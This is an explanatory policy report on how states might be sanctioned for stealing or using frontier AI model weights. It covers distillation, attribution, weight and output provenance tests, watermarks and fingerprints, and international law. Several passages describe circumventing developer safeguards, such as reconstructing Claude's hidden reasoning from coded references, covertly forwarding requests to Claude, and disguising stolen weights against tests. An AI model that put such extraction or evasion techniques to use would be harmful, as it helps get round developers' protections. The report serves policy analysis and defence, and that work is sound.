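# Sanctions against states that acquire or use stolen frontier AI models

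## Stolen model weights and the kinds of sanctions

Sanctions are economic penalties or restrictions that a state or group of states imposes on another state, or on its companies, officials or banks. Governments have used them in response to nuclear programmes, invasions and computer crime. Sanctions against a state for acquiring a stolen frontier AI model, one at or near the highest capability of its time, are so far hypothetical. Such sanctions would matter most if some countries agreed to limit advanced AI and others stayed outside the agreement. A non-member state could then steal a kind of model that the members had agreed not to build.

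Most threats of sanctions over AI models up to late 2026 concern Chinese companies that train their own models on the outputs of American ones. Those threats are evidence about stolen models only by analogy.

### Model weights and limits on training

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that are set during training and determine how the model responds. A thief would take the file that contains them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) puts the number of weights in current systems at hundreds of billions to trillions. At one byte per weight, a trillion weights take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone with the file and suitable computers can run the model without the developer's permission or knowledge.

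A developer cannot recall a weights file once it has been stolen. The developer still has the original, so there is nothing to return, and the copy works just as well. A state that deletes the file in front of inspectors may keep another copy elsewhere, and no inspection can prove that it doesn't. By contrast, a company can shut off stolen access to a model that runs on its own servers. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes Jet Night, an underground service that resells access to AI models. Its operators have announced several outages, probably because victims discovered the break-ins and revoked the stolen keys.

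Most proposals for international limits on AI restrict training, the large computation that produces the weights. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, or single arithmetic steps) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Existing models could stay in use. They estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times the proposed ceiling. They consider such limits verifiable because frontier development needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors can find and monitor.

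A state that steals the weights skips the training run, so it crosses neither threshold and inspectors have no large training job to find. It also avoids the cost of training. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, puts large training runs at hundreds of millions of dollars and cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that they will pass $1 billion by 2027. Theft also saves time. Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States and China halted development without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next closest actor would catch up in a couple of years. Theft could cut that to the time needed to copy the weights and find machines to run them on, though the need for machines gives the members of an agreement some leverage over the thief.

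Advocates of a halt have noticed the gap. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) is a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a worldwide halt and also produced the draft agreement. Barnett and Scher list security for model weights among the things a halt requires, then ask what levers exist other than computing power and security. Sanctions are one candidate, and would have to work mainly where security had failed or looked likely to fail.

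### Theft, distillation, purchase and use

American politicians use the word "theft" loosely when they discuss AI models. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act in April 2026, but CNAS presents the bill as a measure against copying a model through its answers, which involves no stolen files. The differences matter for sanctions because each act needs different proof and may have a different culprit.

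Weight theft means copying the file of model weights itself, either by breaking in or through an insider. For example, an intelligence service commits weight theft if it bribes an engineer at an AI company to carry the weights out on a drive.

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which copies part of its ability without taking its weights. Developers routinely and legitimately distil their own models, but covert, large-scale distillation is disputed. Three US agencies alleged in a joint advisory, summarised in Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), that the Chinese company Z.AI had by mid-2026 drawn billions of tokens (fragments of text) from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to improve its own models' reasoning. Distillation produces an approximation of the stronger model, and sometimes a poor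 one. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) that argues for sanctions, concedes that a stronger model's outputs do not always improve the weaker one. It also cites the AI company Anthropic's point that distillation at scale still takes substantial computing power. Because distillation requires training, a limit on training can catch a state that distils, but it misses one that steals the finished weights.

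If a state bought stolen weights from a thief, the state holding the model would not be the party that broke in. The closest known trade is in access to models and in their outputs. Jet Night offers unlimited use of leading models for about $60 a month, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. Google's threat analysts think only a seller using stolen keys could charge so little. They also found that one group tends to break in and another to resell the access. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) adds that foreign actors buy logs of other people's conversations with American models. If stolen weights were sold in the same way, a government could obtain a frontier model without hacking anyone, and perhaps without knowing exactly where the seller got it.

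Use means running a model for some purpose, wherever the model came from. CNAS gives the example of Unit 61716 of the Chinese army, which handles psychological warfare against Taiwan and has worked with a Chinese firm on a system that runs on a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so the unit did not need to steal them. A rival government may object strongly to that use but not to the acquisition. The user also does not need to own the hardware. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times article, reports that criminal and state-linked groups break into companies' cloud servers and run their own AI models there at the companies' expense.

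The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 already separates some of these roles. It directs the president to sanction foreign persons who knowingly took part in significant theft of US trade secrets, knowingly benefited from it, or gave it significant support, where the theft poses a significant threat to national security or the economy. A thief, a buyer and a broker could each fall under one of those categories. IAPS wants the government to consider using the act against distillation, but admits that treating capabilities drawn out through a model's answers as a trade secret would be a novel reading. A guarded weights file is a much more conventional trade secret, so on this point the legal case against weight theft should be easier to make than the case against distillation.

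### The public record

By December 2026 no confirmed case of a state stealing the weights of a frontier model had become public. Alper noted for Reuters, in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, that few cases of weight theft by anyone are known. The article covers letters from Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. Khanna warned that a Chinese theft of advanced weights could immediately erase the American lead, and he asked the companies for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to access their weights illegally. His request suggests that even a well-placed legislator had been able to learn little about such attempts.

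In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese AI models, concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and recommended imposing costs on illicit extraction. The committee does not allege a theft of weights in any of the report's five headline findings, though the report also has a classified annex.

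The closest recent incident was a pair of breaches in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, which hosts models for more than 10,000 business customers. The first exposed "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" from a limited set of accounts, according to *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a Bloomberg article in Claims Journal. Investigators attributed that breach to a well-known criminal group with financial motives, according to Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026). In the second breach, the intruders reached development machines through an outside cloud provider. The Russian business outlet Инк reports that Fireworks listed model weights among the compromised material, but Greig mentions only datasets and other AI-related data. Even if Инк is right, the weights probably belonged to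 customers' versions of openly available models, since serving such models is a large part of the company's business. None of these accounts connects either breach to a government.

The absence of a confirmed case is weak evidence that no theft has happened. A company may never notice that someone copied a file, and one that does notice has commercial reasons to keep quiet. An intelligence agency that learns of a theft by spying on the thief may stay silent to protect its source. Without a confirmed case, nobody can show how a state that stole frontier weights responded to a penalty, so the evidence for designing sanctions has to come from other thefts and other restricted technologies.

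### Three families of sanctions and four purposes

Financial sanctions include blocking sanctions, which freeze the assets of a person or company and ban dealings with them, and secondary sanctions, which penalise third parties, such as foreign banks, that deal with a sanctioned target. Most American financial sanctions are based on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA).

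Technology sanctions restrict equipment, software and know-how. The best-known American instrument is the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties that may receive controlled goods and technology only under licence. IAPS envisages that officials would refuse licences by default for the AI companies it has in mind.

Trade sanctions restrict ordinary commerce through import bans, punitive tariffs or an embargo on a product such as oil. A ban on chip exports also restricts trade, but this report groups it with technology sanctions because it aims at a particular capability rather than the target's general income. So far Washington has turned to the first two families of sanctions. Shortly before the White House accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI in July 2026 of distilling an Anthropic model, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that sanctions and the Entity List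 were both under consideration for foreign companies that stole American intellectual property (Hamit, 2026, *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*).

Any of these measures can serve several purposes, and which purposes remain possible depends on how far the thief has got. Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening a penalty for it. Compellence means pressuring a state to stop or undo what it is already doing. Denial means withholding what a state needs to carry out or profit from an act, whatever the state intends. Signalling a norm means showing other states and companies that an act is unacceptable, even if the target never changes course.

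| Family | Before a theft | After a theft | Once the model is in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | Deterrence, by threatening to freeze assets and cut off banks | Compellence, weakly, since nobody can verify deletion; denial of payment to thieves and brokers; signalling | Compellence to end a visible use; denial of income from it; signalling |
| Technology | Denial in advance, by keeping chips scarce; deterrence, by threatening a cut-off | Denial of the chips and cloud services needed to run the file; signalling | Denial of spare parts and expansion; compellence, if relief is on offer |
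| Trade | Deterrence, by threatening exports the state depends on | Compellence, with the same weakness over deletion; signalling | Compellence, by offering relief for a halt that inspectors can check; signalling |

IAPS argues for deterrence in the context of distillation. It argues that the companies that broke the American developers' terms of service presumably knew they were doing so, and went ahead because the expected cost was trivial compared with the value of what they gained. By the same reasoning, a state that weighs costs against gains will refrain from theft only if *p* × *C* is greater than *V*, where *p* is the probability that other states identify and punish it, *C* is the cost of the sanctions and *V* is the value of the model to the state. If the state puts its chance of being caught and punished at one in four, the sanctions have to cost it more than four times what the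 model is worth. *C* includes only costs that the state could avoid by not stealing, so a penalty that it already bears, or expects to suffer anyway, does not deter it.

Compellence is better suited to distillation than to weight theft. A company that distils needs continued access to the models it copies, and pressure can interrupt that access. According to CNAS, the Chinese developer MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. A theft of weights, however, may be complete before anyone notices. The sanctioning state can then demand only that the weights be deleted, which nobody can verify, or that their use stop, which outsiders can verify only where the use leaves traces. Sanctions after a theft may therefore do more to deter future thefts than to undo the one that prompted them.

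Sanctions cannot deny a state the stolen file itself. In *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic*, the technology editor of the news site Semafor argued that software cannot be stopped at the border and that the remedy is to harden one's own defences. The argument is sound for the file, but weights are useless without hardware, which does cross borders. Technology sanctions can therefore aim to deny a state that hardware, a purpose that does not depend on deterrence.

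IAPS expects an Entity List designation to warn cloud providers and chip distributors that dealing with the listed company carries regulatory risk. Because the risk is commercial, the warning can work even if most governments are indifferent. A norm against stealing weights would need many states to treat the act as wrong. It would be harder to establish if governments kept calling distillation "theft" too, because the line between accepted and forbidden distillation is much less clear.

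### The state that made no promise

A treaty generally binds only the states that accept it, so a training ceiling agreed between the United States and China would create no duty for a third country, which would break no promise by building or running a large model. The theft may well be wrong on other grounds, such as the intrusion into a company's computers or the taking of its trade secrets. Those grounds do not obviously extend to running the model afterwards, and even less obviously to a state that bought the file or trained a comparable model itself. Scher and colleagues foresee economic sanctions against reluctant states to bring them into the agreement. Pressuring a state to accept a rule is harder to justify to other governments than punishing it for breaking one, and the members would have to say openly which of the two they were doing.

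## How to show that a state has stolen a model or is using one

A government that wants to sanction a state over a stolen model must establish four things: that someone copied the weights, who did it, that a model now in use derives from them, and that the state is responsible rather than only a company or a criminal. Each requires different evidence, often held by different parties. A developer may be able to prove from its own records that a file left its servers but not know who has it.

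### The theft and the thief

The developer and any cloud company that stores its files hold most of the evidence of a theft. Access logs record which accounts opened the weights, and network records show large transfers to outside addresses. A terabyte is hard to move unnoticed all at once, but an intruder can send it in small pieces over weeks. An insider who carries the weights out on a drive leaves no trace in the network records.

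Insiders are easier to identify than outside intruders, because an employer's records link actions to a named person. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes how US prosecutors charged a former Google software engineer in 2024 with taking AI trade secrets and passing them to two companies in China. Even proving those charges would not show that the Chinese government had asked for the material.

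To identify outside intruders, investigators compare their servers, malware, habits and targets with those of known groups. In a typical case, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) linked an espionage campaign against Ukrainian and European governments to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western governments tie to Russian intelligence. The evidence was a Russian-speaking operator, the choice of targets and methods consistent with Russian state espionage. This attribution relies on resemblance, and another group could imitate some of those features.

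An unusually sophisticated intrusion is also much weaker evidence of state involvement than it used to be. Anthropic found that AI now lets lone criminals sustain campaigns that recently needed many skilled operators, so a government can no longer argue that only an intelligence service could have broken into an AI company. Shared infrastructure makes attribution harder too. Anthropic traced two pools of fraudulent accounts to the Chinese company Alibaba, then found that some of the accounts were also carrying requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

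### Comparing weights

Once a suspect model is in use, investigators can test whether it derives from the stolen one. The most reliable tests need the weights of both models. A model's weights start as random numbers, and two models that start from different numbers end up with unrelated weights even if they learn the same skills from the same data. If a thief trains the stolen model further, its weights usually change only slightly, so much of the original pattern survives.

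The tester first checks whether the two files have compatible dimensions, such as the number of layers and the width of each. A thief can shuffle the units within a layer, and rearrange their connections to match, without changing the model's answers. The tester therefore aligns the files by looking for the rearrangement that brings them closest together, then measures their similarity layer by layer. Finally, the tester calculates a p-value, which is the probability of finding a match at least this close if the models had been trained independently.

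Zhu, Ahmed, Kuditipudi and Liang developed tests of this kind in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025). They compared all 210 pairs from 21 openly available models, some of which descended from others, and correctly identified every related pair. The tests' p-values are exact only under certain assumptions about how the models were trained. For cases where a thief may have disguised the file, they proposed another test, which matches the models' internal activity as they process text. It worked reliably in their experiments, but its scores lack the same mathematical guarantee.

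None of this detects distillation. A distilled model starts training from its own random weights, so its final weights need not resemble those of the model it learned from.

Even with both models' files, people can still disagree about whether one model was derived from the other. In July 2025 a group calling itself HonestAGI claimed that Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE derived from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. The group calculated how widely certain weights in each layer of each model spread around their average. The two models' results had a correlation of 0.927, where 1 would be a perfect match. Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied that it had built Pangu by continuing to train another company's model, and said it had respected the licences of the open-source code it used.

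The weights of both models were public, so anyone could recalculate the correlation, but people disagreed about what it meant. A profile of a few dozen values per model leaves out almost everything in the weights, and models with similar designs may have similar profiles even if they were trained independently. A correlation of 0.927 is weak evidence until someone shows that unrelated models rarely score as high. Alibaba had also released that version of Qwen under a permissive licence, so proof that Huawei's model was derived from it would have embarrassed Huawei but would not have shown that it stole secret weights.

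### Comparing outputs, and watermarks

If a suspect model's owner lets customers use it but keeps its weights private, a tester can examine only its answers. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena gave models the same prompts and counted how often two models produced the same next token. Any two competent models agree on many obvious continuations, so the researchers used the rate of agreement among unrelated models as a baseline. If a suspect matched its supposed parent significantly more often than that, they classified it as derived from the parent.

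The method was tested on two collections with more than 600 models between them. Its precision was 90 to 95 percent, so 5 to 10 percent of the models it flagged were not descendants. Its recall was 80 to 90 percent, so it missed 10 to 20 percent of the real descendants. The largest models in the study had 4 billion weights. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, 700 times as many, and the error rates may not be the same for models of that size.

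Output tests can't easily distinguish stolen weights from distillation, because a distilled model also learns to answer like the original. The tester also has to trust that the service is running the model it advertises. Anthropic reported that Moonshot had silently forwarded customers' requests to Claude, Anthropic's own model, and displayed the answers as Kimi's. In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. A tester whose queries to Kimi were forwarded could have found a perfect match with Claude because the answers came from Claude.

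A developer can prepare evidence in advance by watermarking its model's text. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) describes one method. Before the model picks each word, the software uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into favoured and disfavoured words, then nudges the choice towards the favoured ones. A reader notices nothing, but someone with the key can count the favoured words in a long passage and find more than chance would produce.

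Sander and colleagues showed in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) that such a watermark leaves a trace in a second model trained on the text. They could detect the trace with a p-value below one in 100,000 even when watermarked text made up 5 percent of the training data. Watermarks are therefore promising for detecting distillation, but they do little to detect weight theft, because the software that selects the words adds the watermark and a thief can run the weights with different software.

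A developer can train a fingerprint into a model's weights, and anyone who copies the weights also copies the fingerprint. The developer teaches the model to give an unusual, prearranged reply to a secret prompt, then sends that prompt to any model it suspects is a stolen copy. The developer must be able to query the suspected model, and further training may erase the fingerprint.

### Two false accusations in 200

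Even a test with a small error rate is likely to produce false accusations when an agency screens many models. If the test wrongly flags 1 percent of models unrelated to the stolen one, and the agency screens 200 such models, it should expect 200 × 0.01 = 2 false accusations. The probability of at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 percent.

Suppose one more model is tested that does derive from the stolen weights, and that the test detects such models 90% of the time. On average, the agency will flag 0.9 models that derive from the stolen weights and 2 that don't, so less than a third of its accusations will be correct.

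If the agency sets a stricter threshold, with a false-positive rate of 0.005 percent, the chance of falsely accusing any of the 200 models falls to about 1 percent, but the agency will miss more real copies. It can also use the test to confirm suspicions about a single model already identified through traffic records or an informant. Repeating the same test on the same models helps much less, because whatever made two unrelated models look alike the first time will probably do so again.

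### Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5

On July 22, 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, wrote on X that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's recently released Fable model to develop Kimi K3. He did not allege that anyone had taken Fable's weights, so the case is only an analogy for weight theft. He said an internal platform let Moonshot switch between access methods to avoid detection. Johnson (2026) reports in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* that Kratsios gave no details of how the government knew.

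The public evidence at that point came mostly from K3's own answers. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* describes a widely shared screenshot in which K3 introduced itself as Claude. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, also published a statistical analysis in which K3 called itself Claude in a significant share of its answers. This suggests that K3's training data included text from Claude, but that text could have come from the many Claude answers people post online. If Moonshot forwarded any of the queries to Claude, then Claude was correctly identifying itself in those answers. Once Moonshot published K3's weights in late July, researchers could rule out forwarding by running the model on their own machines.

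The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* suggested that K3's weak results in cybersecurity and mathematics, beside near-frontier scores on popular benchmarks, could be a sign of distillation. CNAS had already explained that a company produces the same gaps when it concentrates its limited resources on commercially useful skills, so such patterns prove little. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, judged that distillation, probably largely from Fable, clearly contributed to K3's performance but came nowhere close to explaining all of it. That judgment is plausible, but it is an expert's impression, and a government would need more evidence before freezing anyone's assets.

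Moonshot's defenders argued that K3 launched too soon after Fable's release to have been trained on its outputs. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, quotes a Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, who wrote that Fable went public on July 1 and K3 launched on July 15, and joked that the company had trained a frontier model in 15 days. The K3 date is about right. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American government testing bodies, gives July 16. But Fable may have been available before July 1, since Anthropic's safety report on the model, *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, dates from June 9. The report's publication does not prove that outsiders could query Fable that day, but if they could, Moonshot had 37 days between Fable's release and K3's launch.

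Xian is right that nobody trains a model of that size from scratch in either period, but distillation can come late in training. CNAS describes how developers refine a nearly finished model by training it on a stronger model's worked solutions, or by using the stronger model to grade its attempts. Moonshot could have built K3 over many months and used Fable only in the last weeks. The dates therefore show that K3 did not come wholly from Fable, but Fable's outputs could still have improved it.

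Moonshot told China's *National Business Daily* that K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture, according to a Reuters report on TechCentral. That could be true even if Moonshot also used distillation, since a model with a new architecture can still be trained on another model's outputs. China's Commerce Ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, but also argued that distillation was common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

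Stronger evidence arrived in September. Anthropic had attributed 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot in February. In its September report Anthropic put the figure for May to July at more than 23 million, and listed other Chinese companies beside it:

| Company | Exchanges attributed by Anthropic | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July |
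| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

These totals measure access, and not every exchange necessarily became training data. Anthropic also said, however, that Moonshot collected Claude's reasoning to train its own models. Claude normally returns only a coded reference to its reasoning, but Moonshot reportedly saved the reference, opened a new session and got Claude to convert it back into the full text. If this account is accurate, it is much better evidence of distillation than any quirk in K3's answers. Outsiders have to take the attribution largely on trust, because Anthropic published totals and methods but not the underlying logs. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses.

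However, the report does not confirm what Kratsios said about Fable. Anthropic names its Opus models as Moonshot's target. It mentions Fable as a target only for Zhipu, which gave up after Anthropic's safeguards degraded its attempts.

The US government repeated the claim about Fable on September 8 in a joint advisory by the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. They alleged that Moonshot had extracted data from Fable 5 to train K3, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* says Moonshot allegedly used 18 American models.

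The agencies may know things that Anthropic does not. A developer sees only the traffic on its own servers. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, the request goes to Amazon, and CNAS points out that Amazon promises not to share customers' inputs and outputs with model providers. Moonshot may have used Fable this way, or the agencies may have had intelligence from inside the company. The agencies may also have been wrong about which model Moonshot used.

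The advisory's list of models, like Kratsios's claim, needs to be checked against release dates. SecureWorld reports that the agencies tied DeepSeek's campaign to its R1 and V3 models and named GPT-5 among the targets. R1 was first released in January 2025, seven months before GPT-5, so GPT-5 could have contributed only to later versions or other models.

On September 30 OpenAI attributed the core of another campaign, with related activity across more than 15,000 users, to individuals linked to Moonshot. In October The Information, citing anonymous sources, reported that Moonshot had relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train Kimi K3.1 Pro. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that nobody has independently published server logs, account records or training data that would prove the campaigns took place.

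Two American developers and three agencies now accuse Moonshot of large-scale extraction, and they are unlikely to all be mistaken. The narrower claim that started the dispute, that K3 derives partly from Fable, is still supported only by the government's assertion. The difference between the two claims matters because a sanctions order has to specify what the target did.

### When a company's act becomes the state's

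Proof against Moonshot would not by itself show that the Chinese state was responsible. The three agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". According to CyberScoop's summary, their position is that Beijing tacitly encouraged the practice but did not direct it. SecureWorld notes that even the awareness is inferred, without direct evidence. A Chinese embassy spokesman, quoted in The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development.

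The UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility set out the usual rules of international law. A state is responsible for the acts of its own organs, such as its army and intelligence services. It is responsible for a private company's act if the company acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state later acknowledged the act and adopted it as its own. Knowing about the act is not enough. The International Court of Justice applied a demanding version of the control test in 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States over the Contra rebels. The court found that providing money, weapons and training did not make the United States responsible for everything the rebels did. To be responsible, the United States would have needed effective control of the particular operations.

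Personal and institutional ties fall well short of this standard. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* reviewed dozens of Chinese papers and found that researchers working on unauthorised distillation had links to the army, the defence industry and state academies. Such links make state involvement more plausible but do not show that an official ordered a given campaign. To show that, an accuser would want orders, payments tied to the operation, or a record that the thief delivered the weights to a ministry. The accused government holds most of those documents.

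A state can also be responsible for using a stolen model, even if it did not steal it. If an army unit runs the model, that use is an act of the state, but the accuser must still show that the unit knew what it was running, which can be difficult. In one of Anthropic's cases, a user whom the company considered likely affiliated with the Chinese military asked Kimi to analyse surveillance footage of one person. Moonshot passed the request to Claude, so the user was probably using an American model without knowing it.

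### A model on isolated servers

Nearly all the evidence against Moonshot exists because distillation requires contact with the model's developer. Moonshot had to open accounts, send millions of requests and collect the answers, and it then released K3 for anyone to examine. A military that has stolen a weights file can run it on servers with no outside connection and never contact the developer again. Outsiders then have no copy to compare with the original and cannot send it test prompts, so even a fingerprint in the weights is useless. The developer's logs may still contain evidence of the original theft, but not of who is running the model now.

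The missing evidence would have to come from intelligence. A source inside the unit using the system could describe it, or intercepted messages could mention where it came from. The best evidence would be a copy of the model file recovered from the thief, because the developer could compare it directly with the original. Purchases of suitable chips would support the case but would not show which model was running on them.

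Revealing any of these could expose the accuser's sources or methods. Few people may have seen a leaked document, so quoting from it could expose the informant. If the accuser announced that a recovered file matches the original, the thief would learn that someone had got into an isolated network, and would find and close the way in. A neutral laboratory could compare the files and publish only the result, which would protect the developer's secrets but still reveal that the accuser had obtained a copy.

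The accusing government could instead publish its conclusion without the evidence, as Kratsios did, and expect the same disbelief from governments that do not already trust it. Or it could privately brief a few allied intelligence services, which may be enough for a small coalition but gives other states little reason to join. A threat of sanctions is less likely to deter a state that expects its accusers to stay silent to protect a source.

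## Who may lawfully sanction a state that never joined

A government needs legal authority to act even when it has good evidence of a theft. That authority can come from the UN Security Council, from the general rules of international law on how states may treat one another, or from a country's own statutes. The Council can bind every state but often cannot agree. A coalition can act without the Council, though mostly by withholding things its members were already free to withhold. National law is usually the quickest route, and several existing American laws could apply to stolen model weights.

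### The Security Council

If the UN Security Council finds a threat to international peace, Article 41 of the UN Charter lets it order states to cut some or all economic relations with a country. These orders bind all 193 UN members and override their other treaty commitments, including trade agreements. In 2006 the Council imposed sanctions on North Korea over a nuclear test, three years after North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Scher and colleagues cite the case as a precedent for acting against a state that has left an AI agreement.

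The UN Security Council can also create duties for states that have refused a treaty. In Resolution 1540 of 2004, it required every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other private groups, whether or not the state had joined the treaties on those weapons. A similar resolution could forbid all states to acquire or run stolen frontier models. Members of an AI agreement could then sanction a non-member for breaking a rule that applied to it.

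A Security Council decision to impose sanctions needs nine of 15 votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, France or Britain. A permanent member can veto sanctions against itself, because the Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain only when the Council is recommending a peaceful settlement. China or Russia could therefore block any sanctions for its own theft or an ally's. Sanctions against a smaller state would be more likely to pass if the United States and China had founded the agreement together, as Scher and colleagues propose, because both would then have an interest in punishing the theft, but Russia could still veto them.

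### What a coalition may do without the Council

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that hasn't joined it unless that state consents. But a state can consent without joining. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT but has declared itself bound by its principles and admits inspectors under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scher and colleagues would like a similar arrangement for AI, because Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips.

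Members may stop dealing with an outsider without its consent. International lawyers call an unfriendly but lawful act "retorsion", such as refusing visas, ending aid, or declining to sell chips that no treaty obliges the seller to supply. In the Nicaragua case of 1986, the International Court of Justice held that a state need not generally keep trading with another for longer than it sees fit, but that the American trade embargo on Nicaragua broke a treaty of friendship and commerce between the two countries. Each coalition member would therefore have to check its own treaties with the target.

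A countermeasure is an otherwise illegal act, such as suspending a treaty, that a state may take in response to another state's illegal act. Freezing a foreign central bank's reserves probably needs this justification, because such assets are usually immune. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles set strict conditions on countermeasures. The injured state must generally first call on the other to comply. Its response must be proportionate, reversible as far as possible, and intended to make the other state stop and repair the harm, not to punish it.

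Those conditions fit weight theft badly, because the theft is already over and nobody can verify deletion. The injured state could still demand compensation for the developer, but it could not lawfully take a countermeasure only to deter future thefts. A countermeasure is also illegal if the target state turns out to be innocent. Retorsion requires no proof of wrongdoing, so it is much safer when the evidence is uncertain or secret.

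Only the injured state clearly has a right to take countermeasures. If a foreign intelligence service stole weights from an American company, the United States would be the obvious injured state, and Germany or Japan might have no injury of its own. The International Law Commission left open whether other states may take countermeasures when a state breaches a duty owed to the whole international community. Western governments froze Russian central bank reserves in 2022 although Russia had attacked Ukraine and not them, and some lawyers treat this as support for a wider right. Governments disagree about collective countermeasures against cyber operations. Estonia's president claimed a right to take them in 2019, and France rejected the idea the same year. Even the wider right would cover only breaches of a duty owed to the whole international community, such as the ban on aggression, and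 respect for a foreign company's trade secrets is not an established duty of that kind.

It is also unclear whether the theft itself would break international law. No general treaty bans espionage in peacetime, and most states able to spy do so. Lawyers who consider a remote intrusion illegal usually argue that it violates the sovereignty of the state where the computers are. France holds that breaking into computers on its territory can violate its sovereignty, while the British government has said since 2018 that it sees no specific rule to that effect. If the British view is right, quietly copying a weights file may be lawful under international law even though it is a crime under national law. In that case, not even the United States could take countermeasures.

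The closest thing to a specific rule is a commitment that G20 leaders made at Antalya in November 2015. They agreed that no country should conduct or support the theft of intellectual property through computer networks to give its companies a competitive advantage. China and Russia accepted this, but it is a political promise and not binding law, and North Korea and Iran do not belong to the G20. The commitment also does not cover theft for military or intelligence purposes, such as an army stealing a model to write malware or plan operations, which would probably worry members of an AI agreement most.

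Trade sanctions on a member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) may also breach WTO rules, which restrict export bans and discriminatory tariffs. Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade makes an exception for measures that a member considers necessary for its essential security, including in war or another "emergency in international relations". The United States maintains that each member decides for itself whether the exception applies. In 2019, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, a WTO panel ruled that panels may decide whether an emergency exists. In 2022 another panel rejected the security defence of American steel and aluminium tariffs. The United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has lacked the judges to hear cases since December 2019, so the ruling never took effect. A country that lost a case over AI sanctions could do the same. North Korea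 and Iran are not WTO members, so the exception matters mainly for sanctions on China and Russia.

### How draft AI agreements treat outsiders

A treaty can restrict trade with outsiders without binding them, because the duty falls on the members who sell. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer required its members to ban trade in controlled chemicals with states that had not joined. Article VI of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues takes the same approach to AI chips and the machines that make them. Sales of either to non-members would face a presumption of denial, while chip sales between members would normally be approved.

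Members would also need authorisation to sell outsiders any other chip made with a 28-nanometre or finer process. Manufacturers have used the 28-nanometre process since about 2011, so the rule would cover the processors in ordinary phones. Scher and colleagues present access to chips as a reward for joining. The rule would also let members put pressure on an outsider's whole electronics industry, though at a cost to their own exporters.

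Outsiders could still rent AI chips in member states and use members' models over the internet. Scher and colleagues mention bans on both as optional additions. Renting chips matters more for a state with a stolen model, because it could upload the model to a rented server. International monitors would watch that server, but the draft assigns them to detect forbidden training, and they might not recognise a stolen model that was only answering questions.

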